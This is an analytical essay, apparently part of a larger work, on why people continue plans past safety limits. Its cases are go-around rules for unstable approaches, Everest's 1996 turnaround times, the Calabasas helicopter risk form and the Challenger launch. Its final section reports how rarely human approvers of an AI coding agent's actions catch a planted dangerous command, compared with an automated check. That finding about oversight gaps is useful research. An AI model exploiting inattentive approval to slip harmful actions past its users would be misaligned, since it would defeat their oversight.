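The pilots who continued may also have been partly right about the risk. Among the randomly assigned pilots, 85 percent of continued approaches took place in clear conditions, compared with 73 percent of those that ended in a go-around. Windshear and slippery runways were less common on the continued approaches. The survey did not independently measure how dangerous each approach was, so it can't show how much of the difference in perceived risk was a mistake.

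All of these answers depend on memory. The events had happened about three years earlier on average, and the pilots knew how they had ended. A pilot who landed safely may remember less danger than there was, and one who went around may remember more. Smith, Jameson and Curtis, in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (2013), found little evidence that pilots were justifying their decisions, because the reasons pilots gave afterwards closely matched their descriptions of the event. But the reasons and the descriptions came from the same memory, so a pilot who had rationalised the decision would probably give matching answers too.

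The randomly assigned groups were also less alike than one would expect. More than twice as many pilots recalled continuing as recalled going around, and 14 percent of those who recalled continuing were based in Asia, compared with 27 percent of those who recalled going around. If more pilots dropped out of one group than the other, the comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

A study of incident reports gives the awareness finding only weak support. Ross and Tomko (2021) analysed 95 reports filed voluntarily by US airline crews between 2012 and 2016 in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*. They tested whether any of nine human factors, such as fatigue, workload or time pressure, predicted that a crew would continue an unstabilized approach. None was a significant predictor, though poor situational awareness came closest.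 The odds of continuing were 2.9 times as high when it was present, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 8.9. Crews continued in about 63 percent of the reports, far below the usual 97 percent, which shows how much a voluntary sample can differ from ordinary flying.

### Rules worded as guidance

In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes criticise limits that read as suggestions. Such limits could also help exceptions become normal faster. If the manual says that a crew "should" go around, a pilot who continues has used judgement, and a safe landing seems to confirm it. The same landing is still a violation if the manual says "must", and a manager has a clear reason to ask about it. Berman and Dismukes therefore recommend that airlines publish stable-approach limits as hard-and-fast rules, and train and check pilots on them as such.

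The argument is plausible, but it rests on a study of 19 accidents, not a comparison of airlines with differently worded rules. Firm wording is clearly not enough, since most airlines' policies already require a go-around and crews still continue almost every time. A mandatory rule becomes optional in practice if managers accept every exception.

### Whether the limit is in the wrong place

If 97 percent of crews ignore a limit and nearly all of them land safely, the limit may be too strict. William Curtis, who co-chaired the Foundation's project, told Premium on Safety (2020) that pilots who continued and pilots who went around both found their airline's criteria unrealistic for the flight in question. In their survey answers, though, both groups on average agreed slightly with their company's policies.

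Smith and colleagues also asked 1,754 of the pilots when they would go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80 percent saw no need to do so at 10 knots above the reference speed, which is within the Foundation's existing limit of 20. Pilots were stricter about being off the correct path. At 500 feet, only about 10 percent would accept a larger deviation than the published limits allow. The pilots therefore disagree with the rules selectively, which is evidence against the idea that they ignore limits in general.

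Unstable approaches do seem to be more dangerous than stable ones, but estimates of how much vary widely. The earlier formula for relative risk gives a rough comparison if 4 percent of approaches are unstable and they account for a share s of accidents:

relative risk = (s ÷ 0.04) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ 0.96)

| Events counted | Share involving an unstable approach | Implied risk compared with a stable approach |
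|---|---|---|
| Approach and landing accidents, historical Flight Safety Foundation data | 66% | 47 times |
| Runway excursions on landing, 16 years of Flight Safety Foundation data | 48% | 22 times |
| Approach and landing accidents, 2012–2016, International Air Transport Association | 16% | 5 times |

*Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* cites the airline association's figure, which is much lower than the Foundation's, perhaps because the two used different definitions. Using data from 2024 and 2025, the Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the risk of an adverse outcome is 80 to 100 times higher when an unstable approach is continued.

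Even the highest of these estimates isn't enough to decide what a crew should do at 500 feet. The approach is already unstable by then, so the crew needs to know whether landing from it is riskier than going around. The Flight Safety Foundation says crews should go around only when landing is riskier.

Pilots who go around may lose control of the aircraft, stray from the required path or come too close to other traffic, and they get little practice at it. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around once in every 340 approaches, or about 2,900 times per million. If they also went around from the 38,800 unstable approaches per million that they now continue, they would go around about 14 times as often. One in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a limit on the aircraft's performance. At that rate, full compliance would add nearly 3,900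 such outcomes per million approaches, although most would not be accidents and crews might improve with practice.

The Foundation's review of 64 go-around events suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic. High-risk go-arounds were less likely than moderate-risk ones to follow an unstable approach and more likely to surprise the crew. Crews had delayed the decision to go around in 39 percent of the high-risk events and 8 percent of the moderate-risk ones. A prompt go-around from an unstable approach may therefore be safer than the average go-around. But the reviewers did not choose the events at random, and only 18 were high-risk.

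Researchers from the US aviation regulator and NASA tested how high the limit should be. For *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues had 36 airline pilots make more than 3,000 landings in three types of simulator. Each run began at 500, 300 or 100 feet, often with the aircraft too fast, descending too quickly or off the correct path. The pilots had to land every time, with a tailwind and a wet runway. Landings that began at 300 feet were about as good on average as those that began at 500, but those that began at 100 feet were significantly worse. The researchers concluded that a limit of 300 feet could be acceptable.

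This supports the view that 500 feet is stricter than necessary, but the largest deviations from the correct path were three times as great in the 500-foot runs as in the 300-foot runs, so the experiment doesn't show that pilots could correct the largest ones from 300 feet. Large deviations also produced more unusually poor landings, which are more likely to lead to accidents, even when the average landing hardly changed. The experimenters told pilots before each run exactly how the aircraft was off target. A tired crew that has struggled with an approach for several minutes may not know this, and according to Berman and Dismukes, a higher limit is most useful in that situation.

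The Flight Safety Foundation's 2017 report recommended that airlines redefine their limits and avoid criteria so strict that crews are unlikely to go around when they break them. It proposed making a go-around mandatory only from 300 feet down. A crew could miss the target at 1,000 or 500 feet only if it could still meet the next one. The proposal would also lower the speed limit from 20 knots above the reference speed to 10.

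The Foundation chose 300 feet by considering an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines at idle. Regulations allow the engines up to eight seconds to reach the power needed to climb, during which the aircraft would lose

1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet

which leaves 100 feet to spare.

The report also recommended letting crews adjust some limits to the conditions, within guidelines set by the airline. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before starting the descent, the crew could agree to extend this to ten seconds for a long, dry runway, but could not change the limit for a short, slippery one.

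The Foundation proposed the new limits for trial rather than adopting them immediately. A lower limit would raise compliance on paper even if crews flew as before, since many approaches that now break the rule would then comply with it. The proposal would improve safety only if crews treated 300 feet as a firmer limit than they now treat 500. Smith and colleagues warned in 2013 that lowering the height without making crews more alert could increase the risk.

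## The 1996 Everest disaster and the two o'clock rule

Evidence about the best-known broken turnaround rule in mountaineering comes mostly from one day, whereas airlines can compare the few unstable approaches that end in accidents with the many that don't. On 10 May 1996, two guided teams were still climbing towards the summit of Everest in mid-afternoon. A storm caught them on the way down, and five of their members died. Business teachers have since used the disaster as an example of people ignoring a fixed turnaround time, partly because of sunk costs. But survivors disagree about what the time was, and one wrote that his leader had still not announced one by mid-morning.

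Most of what is known about the day comes from memory. Jon Krakauer, a journalist who climbed as a client, wrote the best-known account, *Into Thin Air* (1997). He once asked three other people about an incident all four had witnessed high on the mountain, and they could not agree on when it happened, what anyone had said, or even who was there.

### The plan for summit day

Rob Hall, a New Zealander, led one team, with two other guides and eight clients. The clients had each paid as much as $65,000. Scott Fischer, an American, led the other, with two other guides and six clients on the final climb. A Taiwanese team went up the same day, although its leader, Makalu Gau, had told Hall and Fischer that he would not.

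Around midnight, climbers leave the highest camp, which is at about 7,900 metres on a pass called the South Col. They hope to reach the summit, at 8,848 metres, by midday and return before dark. Near the top they cross a lesser peak, the South Summit, and then climb the Hillary Step, a cliff about 12 metres high. Ed Viesturs, a guide who had worked with Hall, told NOVA in 1997 that he allowed 12 hours and two bottles of oxygen for the way up, and about four hours and one bottle for the way down.

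Darkness fell at about 19:00, so the formula for the latest turning time gives

latest time to leave the summit = 19:00 − 4 hours − margin = 15:00 − margin

Anyone who left the summit after 15:00 at a normal pace would finish the descent in the dark, even in good weather. A one-hour margin before that gives a turnaround time of 14:00, and a two-hour margin gives 13:00. Survivors have named both hours as the turnaround time.

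### 10 May, hour by hour

Hall's team set out at 23:30 on 9 May and Fischer's about half an hour later, according to Mission-Centered Solutions' *Case Study* (2010), a timeline drawn from Krakauer's book. The first climbers reached the Balcony, a shoulder at about 8,400 metres, around 05:30 and had to wait while others fixed ropes. They waited again at the South Summit, for more than an hour according to *A Time To Live, A Time To Die* (1997) by Charlotte Fox, one of Fischer's clients.

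At about 11:00 Hall told his clients Stuart Hutchison and John Taske that the summit was still three hours away. They and Lou Kasischke turned back at 11:30. Frank Fischbeck had gone down earlier because he did not feel right. Beck Weathers, who could hardly see, was at the Balcony, where Hall had made him promise to wait until Hall returned. In all, five of Hall's eight clients stopped short of the summit.

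The other three reached the summit, along with all six of Fischer's clients and all six guides, including the two leaders. The table leaves out the Sherpas because accounts differ on which of them did.

| Reached the summit | Guides and clients | Died on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| Between 13:00 and 13:30 | Adams, Beidleman, Boukreev, Harris, Krakauer, Klev Schoening | Harris |
| About 14:15 | Fox, Gammelgaard, Groom, Hall, Madsen, Namba, Pittman | Hall, Namba |
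| Between 15:40 and about 16:00 | Fischer, Hansen | Fischer, Hansen |

Some of these times are uncertain. *1996* (Viesturs and Roberts, 2006) puts Hall on the summit well after 15:00. But in Breashears's 2008 documentary *Storm Over Everest*, Helen Wilton, who managed Hall's base camp, recalls that he radioed her from the top at 14:30. Fox checked her own watch on the summit at 14:15.

The delays continued at the summit. Neal Beidleman, one of Fischer's guides, arrived at 13:25 and waited for the rest of the team. Fox told him she was going down, but he wanted to keep the group together. They left at about 15:10, an hour and three-quarters after Beidleman had arrived. On the way down they met Fischer, who was still climbing. He reached the top at 15:40, sick and exhausted.

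Hall waited on the summit for Doug Hansen, a postal worker who had failed to reach it with him the year before. Hansen came into view at about 16:00, and Hall went down to help him up the last stretch. By 16:30 the two had descended only to the top of the Hillary Step. Hansen had run out of oxygen and could not get down the Step, and Hall would not leave him.

The storm reached full force between 17:00 and 18:00. Eleven climbers got down to the South Col but could not find the tents, which were about 300 metres away. When the weather eased around midnight, those who could walk reached camp and sent help. Anatoli Boukreev, another of Fischer's guides, went out alone and found three more of the team's clients, who all survived. Yasuko Namba, a client of Hall's, died close to camp. Weathers, whom the others had given up for dead, walked into camp the next afternoon.

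Fischer died on the ridge above the South Col. Andy Harris, one of Hall's guides, had started back up with oxygen for Hall and Hansen, and neither Harris nor Hansen returned. Hall survived the night near the South Summit and spoke to his wife by radio on the evening of 11 May, but rescuers could not reach him.

The same storm killed three men on the Tibetan side of the mountain. Tsewang Smanla, Dorje Morup and Tsewang Paljor were on an expedition from India's Indo-Tibetan Border Police. They reported reaching the summit in zero visibility, although ExplorersWeb's *The 1996 Everest Tragedy, 30 Years Later* notes that many believe they stopped short of it. Their deaths brought the storm's toll to eight. Four other people died on Everest that season in separate incidents, according to the American Alpine Club's *Rob Hall, 1961-1996* (1997).

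### One o'clock, two o'clock or no fixed hour

The phrase "two o'clock rule" comes from *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies* (Roberto, 2005). Michael Roberto, who then taught at Harvard Business School, attributes it to Fischer. Anyone who clearly could not reach the top by 14:00 was to turn back, and the guides were to order them down if they did not. Fox also remembers the team agreeing in camp on 14:00, and she thought her own arrival at 14:15 was close enough.

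The timeline does not support Roberto's statement that nearly all the team members also reached the summit after 14:00. Of the 15 guides and clients who got there, six arrived by 13:30, and seven more were only about 15 minutes late by Fischer's rule.

The evidence about Hall's team is less consistent. Krakauer recalls that Hall repeatedly lectured the clients on the importance of a turnaround time, but he also writes in his book that Hall still had not announced the time by mid-morning on 10 May. The LitCharts study guide to *Into Thin Air* summarises the passage as saying that Hall had suggested 13:00 or 14:00 without committing to either.

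The clients who turned back remember a firmer limit. In Breashears's film, Kasischke says he looked at his watch and knew he could not make "the 1:00 PM turnaround time". Hutchison also referred to a 1:00 PM limit "dictated by Rob". Krakauer's book quotes Hutchison's sentence without those three words, according to *Factual Errors and Journalistic Lapses in Into Thin Air by Jon Krakauer* (2025), a list by the book's most persistent critic, Michael Tracy. PBS reports that Taske turned back because he could not meet the set time, although in the film he talks about running out of oxygen and descending in the dark.

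Viesturs, who was on the mountain with another team, calls 14:00 the standard turnaround time on Everest and implies that Hall normally insisted on it. Krakauer's more recent statements have not settled the matter. In WVXU's *With 'Into Thin Air,' author Jon Krakauer remembers the 1996 Everest disaster* (2026), he says Hall had a rule that anyone not on the summit "by 1 or 2 o'clock" must turn around, and that Hall ignored it.

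Fischer's team probably had a 14:00 limit, and at least two of Hall's clients understood theirs to be 13:00. Whether Hall ever announced a turnaround time to his whole team is still unclear. If he did, he broke his own rule; otherwise, he had failed to set one, which left his clients and guides with no agreed time at which to object.

Whether the limit was 13:00 or 14:00 also affects how to read the decision of the three who turned back. At 11:00 Hall had told two of them that the summit was three hours away, which meant arriving at 14:00. They clearly had to stop if the limit was 13:00, but if it was 14:00 they could have continued, and stopping was a cautious choice. A 13:00 limit would also mean that all six members of Hall's team who reached the summit were late, including Krakauer, who would have been 12 minutes late. Fischer and Hansen were at least an hour and a half late under either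 limit.

### Krakauer, Tracy and the reliability of the record

When Krakauer began answering Tracy with his own videos in 2025, Tracy had 131,000 YouTube subscribers and had posted 16 videos attacking *Into Thin Air*, according to ExplorersWeb's *Jon Krakauer Confronts YouTube Critic With His Own Series of Videos*. Tracy argues that the book's errors form a pattern and that Krakauer shaped the story to fit a narrative. Krakauer acknowledges some errors but says they were honest mistakes.

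Tracy quotes several of these admissions in *Status of the Michael Tracy and Jon Krakauer controversy*. The book placed Krakauer at the foot of the Hillary Step at 13:00, only 12 minutes before he reached the summit. He now gives the time as 12:00 and blames a typing error. He also accepts that he should have reported that Fischer's clients had more oxygen than Hall's.

A more important correction concerns the oxygen at the South Summit. The book describes Harris, confused by lack of oxygen, insisting that full bottles were empty. In his reply to Tracy, Krakauer wrote that most of the bottles were probably not full. In *I wish I'd never gone* (Schaffer, 2026), a National Geographic interview, he nevertheless repeats that the bottles were full and Harris was wrong. Whether they were full matters for explaining the deaths, because Harris told Hall over the radio that there was no oxygen there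 when Hansen urgently needed some.

Tracy and Krakauer also disagree about why climbers waited so long at the South Summit. Krakauer stressed that nobody had fixed the ropes in advance. Tracy cites a book by Mike Groom, Hall's other guide, to argue that Hall had told his team to wait there for him. He also argues that Fischer's team was waiting for oxygen. He cites Fox, who does describe waiting for oxygen, but her article also blames Sherpas who were supposed to leave two hours early to fix the ropes and did not, so her account fits both explanations.

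The admitted errors show that the book's times and places are not always reliable. They are weak evidence about Krakauer's motives, and none of them changes who died or how late Hansen and Fischer were.

In interviews for the thirtieth anniversary, Krakauer made one new factual claim. He said he had learned only a few months earlier, from Fischbeck, that Hall had met Fischbeck going down and tried to persuade him to go back up. Krakauer added that Hansen had also wanted to stop that day, and that Hall talked him into continuing. If this is true, Hall encouraged clients to continue as well as failing to enforce a limit. However, Fischbeck's account reached the public second-hand after 30 years, and memories of the day have shifted. In 1997 Krakauer wrote that more than a dozen people were queuing at the Hillary Step, and in 2026 he put the number at 30.

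Krakauer thinks that Hall was overconfident and felt competitive with Fischer, and that having a journalist on the team gave Hall a reason to get as many clients as possible to the top. He also believes that the catastrophe would not have happened if Hall had let Hansen stop. That may have saved Hansen, Harris and Hall himself, but it is harder to see how it would have saved Fischer, who was sick and climbing late for his own reasons, or the three men on the other side of the mountain.

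### Roberto's explanation

Roberto argues that no single cause explains the disaster, and he looks for causes in individuals, the teams and the way the climb was organised.

He suggests that three biases affected individuals. The climbers were unwilling to write off what they had invested. Hall and Fischer were overconfident after earlier successes. Several seasons of good weather had led them to expect more of it, although storms on Everest are common.

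Roberto describes why people on both teams did not speak up. Hall had told his clients, "I will tolerate no dissension up there." He wanted to keep clients from arguing when he told them to turn back, but the warning also discouraged them from questioning him when he was running late himself. On Fischer's team, Beidleman had serious doubts about climbing so far into the afternoon, but he saw himself as the third-ranking guide and did not want to be pushy. Boukreev, whose English was limited, had kept quiet about his concerns over parts of the plan. Many of the climbers had first met in Nepal and did not know how the others would take criticism.

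This explains some of what happened, though Hall's order did not stop clients from turning themselves back. When Taske told him that he was going down, Hall looked disappointed and replied, "It's your call, pal." But nobody on the team, least of all Hall, could easily turn someone else back.

Ang Dorje, Hall's head Sherpa, did speak up. He says in Breashears's film that he told Hansen it was late, the weather was bad, and they were going down. Hansen shook his head and pointed at the summit. Ang Dorje and another Sherpa, Norbu, then offered to take Hansen up themselves, but Hall sent them down and stayed with Hansen. At about 14:00, Viesturs was watching through a telescope from a lower camp and muttering at the climbers to turn around, but he had no direct radio contact with them.

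The third part of the explanation is tight coupling, accident researchers' term for a system with so little slack that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Krakauer had planned to reach the summit on two bottles of oxygen and collect a third at the South Summit on his way down. When he got back to the Hillary Step, he had to wait more than an hour for climbers coming up the only rope. His oxygen ran out while he waited. The climbers in the queue were late partly because of the earlier delays over ropes and bottles, and they were using up oxygen they would need on the descent.

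Tight coupling is a good explanation for why people were late, and it doesn't assume that any of them were biased, but it doesn't explain why they kept going once they knew they were late.

Roberto's evidence comes mostly from books by survivors, especially Krakauer's, according to Outside's *Will Pemba Sherpa Be On the Quiz?*. He told the magazine that "rules alone are not good safeguards" and that groups must be able to discuss risks as they change. That advice works better in a boardroom than on a summit ridge, where Krakauer thought he had the mental capacity of a slow child.

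### Attachment to the goal

In *Destructive Goal Pursuit* (2006), the management scholar D. Christopher Kayes argues that a goal can become part of how people see themselves, so that signs they may fail lead them to try harder instead of reconsidering. He calls this goalodicy.

Hansen fits the description. He had turned back about 90 metres below the summit in 1995, and Weathers recalled that this had "gnawed at him every single day". He took two jobs to pay for another attempt. Gau, the Taiwanese leader, is another example. His teammate Chen Yu-Nan died after a fall the day before the summit climb. Gau says in the film that he felt he had to go on and finish Chen's goal for him.

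Kayes's idea differs from the sunk cost effect because a person can be deeply attached to a goal before putting much time, money or effort into it. His idea is hard to test on Everest because nearly everyone who gets within a few hours of the summit badly wants to reach it. Kasischke did too, but he turned around. He remembers almost shaking as he asked himself whether to continue because he was so close.

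### Testing the sunk-cost reading

Hall's eight clients had made broadly similar investments. They had trained for the expedition and spent six weeks on it, and most had paid large fees. Five of them stopped anyway. Sunk cost may have made all eight more willing to continue, but it can't explain why only some of them did.

The money already spent is an especially poor explanation for Hansen's case. Hall had given him a large discount to come back, so he may have paid less for the 1996 trip than his teammates. If past investment influenced him more than it did them, the reason would have been his failed attempt and a year of regret. Those are also reasons to want the summit more, regardless of what he had spent.

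Roberto describes the sunk cost bias as especially strong near the summit, but this combines it with the completion effect, which the experiments on unfinished projects separated from sunk cost. The three climbers who turned back at 11:30 were about three hours from the top, while the leading climbers were already at the South Summit. A completion effect would produce this pattern, but so would everyone following a time limit, since the slower climbers could not meet it. Hansen is the exception, because he was among the slowest and went on anyway.

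Hansen's 1995 attempt may show that Hall could enforce a limit near the summit. Hansen had already spent a great deal by then and was closer to the top than the three who gave up in 1996. But Breashears says that Hansen had collapsed at the South Summit, so he and Hall may have turned back because Hansen was exhausted.

The clearest change in the second year was in Hall's position. According to Viesturs and Roberts, he had all but guaranteed Hansen the summit. He also had a reporter on his team and a rival on the mountain whose clients were all going to reach the top. Goal pressure seems to explain Hall's delay better than the money his client had spent, but this is a guess, since Hall died before he could explain his reasoning.

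Some of the deaths had causes largely unrelated to anyone's willingness to continue. The clouds Krakauer saw in the early afternoon looked like the harmless ones that rose from the valley almost every day. Without the storm, the 11 climbers on the South Col would probably have found their tents. Krakauer thinks Hall and Fischer should not have gone up before someone had fixed ropes along the route, because Hall could not have got Hansen across the narrow summit ridge without a fixed rope.

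The police climbers are a rough comparison group. They had no paying clients and were not caught in the queue on the Nepalese side, yet three of them died in the same storm. Evidently, climbers could be high on Everest too late that day even without commercial pressure.

Other teams turned back that week. A Montenegrin party retreated from below the Hillary Step on 9 May in strong wind. Viesturs and Breashears, who were making an IMAX film, had started up a day ahead of Hall and Fischer and went down on 8 May because the weather did not feel right. They had food and equipment at a lower camp and at least two weeks to try again, so they gave up less by retreating than Hansen would have. These decisions attracted little attention because nothing happened afterwards. Chessler (1999), in *After Thin Air*, points out that few of the hundreds of books and expeditions devoted to Everest reached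 the general public. The 1996 climb became famous because it involved deaths, money, rivalry and cameras. Like the aviation accident counts, it cannot show how often people continue past a limit without harm.

### What a late summit does to the risk

Among the guides and clients on the two teams, those who reached the summit later died at a higher rate. One of the six who arrived by 13:30 died, as did two of the seven who arrived at about 14:15 and both who arrived after 15:30. But the deaths were connected. Harris had reached the summit early and died after going back up to help Hall and Hansen. Hall had arrived about an hour and three-quarters before Hansen and died because he waited for Hansen. A late climber can therefore endanger people who were on time, a risk that a climber deciding only for himself may not consider.

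*Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921–2006* (Firth et al., 2008) provides broader evidence. On the standard routes, the median summit time was between 09:00 and 10:00 for climbers who survived, and between 13:00 and 14:00 for those who died. Of 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres, 53 were descending from the summit and another 16 had turned back before reaching it.

Late arrival is probably dangerous in itself, since it leaves less daylight and less oxygen for the descent. But part of the difference must have another source, because climbers who are ill or exhausted arrive late and are also more likely to die, whatever the hour. The median also implies that at least half of those who died had reached the summit before 14:00, so a two o'clock rule would not have turned them back even if it had been perfectly obeyed.

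A late descent can kill even without bad weather. The World (2013) reported that three people died and two disappeared on the way down from the summit on a day without a storm. A queue had delayed them, and they ran out of oxygen before they could get back.

Everest has become safer since 1996. Krakauer told Schaffer that one person died for every five who reached the summit between 1921 and 1996, compared with one for every 68 from 1997 to 2025. He credits extra oxygen, continuous fixed ropes and more guides, who now outnumber clients. Better enforcement of turnaround times may also have helped, but these figures do not isolate its effect.

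The same changes affect the right turnaround time. Two o'clock suited a climber with three bottles of oxygen and a four-hour descent. A climber with more oxygen and a rope all the way down may be able to leave the summit later, while one who must pass hundreds of people on the ridge may need to leave much earlier. In 1996, with far smaller crowds, Krakauer left the summit soon after 13:12 and took about five and a half hours to reach camp. To allow for a descent that long and an hour's margin, he would have needed to start down by 12:30.

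## Whether human approvers enforce a fallback requirement late in a plan

Rob Hall could have ordered Doug Hansen down from Everest, but Hall was climbing too and wanted Hansen to reach the top. One remedy is to give the decision to an approver who is not carrying out the plan. Charter companies, banks and space agencies do this in various forms, as do people who let an AI agent work on their computer but keep the power to refuse its actions. This adds little protection if nobody asks the approver, or if the approver also badly wants the plan to succeed or no longer reads the requests.

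### The Calabasas helicopter and its risk form

On 26 January 2020 a helicopter left Orange County, California, for Camarillo, on the far side of Los Angeles. It carried a pilot and eight passengers, including the retired basketball player Kobe Bryant. The operator, Island Express, could fly passengers only under visual flight rules, so the pilot had to stay out of cloud. Near Calabasas he flew into cloud, tried to climb above it and became disoriented. The helicopter crashed into a hillside, killing everyone on board.

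Island Express pilots filled in an online risk form before flying. Each hazard added points, and a flight that scored 45 or more needed a manager's agreement. Some hazards also triggered their own requirements, whatever the total. If visibility was under 3 miles, the pilot had to call the chief pilot or the director of operations to discuss the weather. If the route needed a special clearance to cross an airport's airspace in poor visibility, the pilot had to write down a "Plan B", which was a simple fallback requirement.

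The pilot completed his form at 06:57, about two hours before take-off, and scored 12. Van Nuys airport, which lay near his route, later reported visibility of 2.5 miles, worse than the forecasts available when he filled in the form. According to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021), an updated form would have required both the call and the Plan B, but the flight would still have counted as low risk. The points work out roughly as follows:

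| Entry on the form | Points | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Form as the pilot filed it | 12 | Nothing further |
| Visibility under 3 miles | +9 | Call to a manager |
| Special clearance on the route | +8 | Written Plan B |
| Credit for making the call | −8 | |
| Updated total | 21 | Manager's agreement needed only from 45 |

The pilot did not update the form, and it is unclear whether he had to. The director of operations told investigators that he expected a new form after any significant change in the weather, but the company had never put this in writing. Two other pilots said they knew of no guidance on when to complete one.

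The NTSB reviewed the company's forms from November 2019 to January 2020 and found none that showed an elevated or high risk. Perhaps pilots cancelled the worst flights before filling in a form. But the threshold was also hard to reach. A ceiling below 1,000 feet added 5 points, and a flight with that ceiling, poor visibility and a special clearance would score only 22 points for the three combined. Island Express never analysed its completed forms, so it could not tell whether the low scores reflected safe flights or a lenient form.

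A call might not have changed the outcome. The accident pilot was the chief pilot, so the only other person to call was the director of operations. The director had checked the weather that morning and expected a delay of an hour at most. He did not contact the pilot because he thought him "more than capable of making his own decisions." The NTSB thought the director probably would not have cancelled the flight if the pilot had called. It thought the written Plan B might have helped more, because a pilot who has already chosen somewhere else to land may find it easier to divert. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with a single accident.

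Air traffic controllers kept the helicopter circling near Burbank for about 11 minutes, told the pilot that visibility was 2.5 miles, and then cleared him through. But their main job was to keep aircraft apart. Under the company's rules, the pilot alone decided whether the weather was good enough to go on.

Island Express was generally willing to cancel flights. It flew about 495 charters in 2019 and recorded 150 weather cancellations, including one for this client. The director had once landed partway through a flight, sent his passengers on by road and spent the night in a hotel. The NTSB found no pressure on the pilot from the company, the broker who arranged the charter or the client. It concluded that he had probably put pressure on himself because he was the client's friend and preferred pilot. If an approver had asked him whether anyone was pushing him to fly, he could have truthfully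 said no.

The board also concluded that the pilot's plan continuation bias had strengthened as he neared the destination. Camarillo was about 24 miles away, or nine minutes at the helicopter's speed, and its weather was good enough for a visual landing. The pilot kept flying at about 140 knots, although his training called for slowing down or landing in the conditions he was flying in. This fits the board's explanation, but the helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder, and the claim that the bias grows with nearness came from earlier literature on pilots. Cloud tends to be lower around that stretch of road than in the valley he had just crossed, so he may have met it too suddenly to consider the remaining distance.

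### The approval of the Challenger launch

Several people had the authority to stop the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, and some of them heard a clear warning the night before. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work, and the company recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

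NASA's managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Another manager, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it, so Thiokol could still stop the launch. Its staff left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Two engineers repeated their objections, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven crew.

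The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation against launching to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol was supposed to give NASA an independent judgement on its boosters, but it also depended on NASA for business, so its managers shared NASA's interest in launching. The commission also found that the senior officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol had first recommended against the launch.

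Other evidence makes the managers' decision look less reckless than it does in hindsight. The engineers' data were incomplete, and hot gas had also leaked past the rings on a launch at 75°F. NASA had no written temperature limit for the joints, so Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch. In her study of the decision, Vaughan argued that the managers were following their usual procedures and did not believe they were gambling with the crew's lives.

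NASA had called off the same launch earlier that day. A problem with a hatch had delayed the countdown, and by the time technicians fixed it, the crosswind at the runway in Florida was over the limit. The crosswind limit was a fallback requirement, because the shuttle would have needed that runway if it had to turn back soon after lift-off. NASA obeyed it despite several earlier postponements. The managers had much the same reasons to want a launch that morning as they had that night, but the crosswind rule already existed and anyone could check it against a wind reading, while the temperature limit was new and open to argument. This suggests that the form of a rule can matter as much as the approver's motives, though the managers may also have thought the crosswind more dangerous.

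### Responsibility for the earlier decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested one reason approvers may go along with a failing plan. He asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice president. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million in research money, then learned how it had performed over the next five years. Others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

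| Who chose the division | Average further funding if it did badly | Average further funding if it did well |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

In Staw's experiment, participants gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves. Staw argued that people invest more to justify their earlier decision. An approver who signed off on the start of a plan may feel the same pull when asked to stop it, even if they did none of the work.

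Even the students who had inherited a failing division gave it almost half the money. There was also no correct answer, because extra research might have rescued the division. The experiment shows that personal responsibility raises commitment, but not that a newcomer will make the right decision.

Some of the best evidence that people who did not start a failing course are readier to end it comes from real decisions in bank lending. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. A bank that expects a borrower not to repay should set money aside for the loss and eventually write off the loan, which means admitting that the lending went wrong. When senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more for losses and write off more bad loans.

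However, new managers have another motive for writing off bad loans soon after they arrive, because people will blame the losses on their predecessors and later results will look better. The new managers did deal with the bad loans, but they may have acted as much out of self-interest as because they saw the loans more clearly. A bank's troubles may also lead it both to replace its managers and to clean up its loans.

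In Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane experiment, students who judged the company from outside were less willing to finish the plane than those who imagined running it, but most would still have finished it. Outsiders may therefore be less committed on average but still vote to continue.

### People who supervise AI agents

The person who approves an AI agent's actions has usually chosen the task and is waiting for the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal through the agent while also judging whether each of its steps is safe.

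In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants under time pressure cared more about finishing than about understanding what the agent had done, which suggests that they checked its work less closely. One said that when rushing, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done". Another did not care which commands the agent ran as long as it reached the goal. These are self-reports, and they do not show how often participants approved something harmful.

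The largest published figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Users can have it ask permission before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

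To find out how many dangerous requests people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

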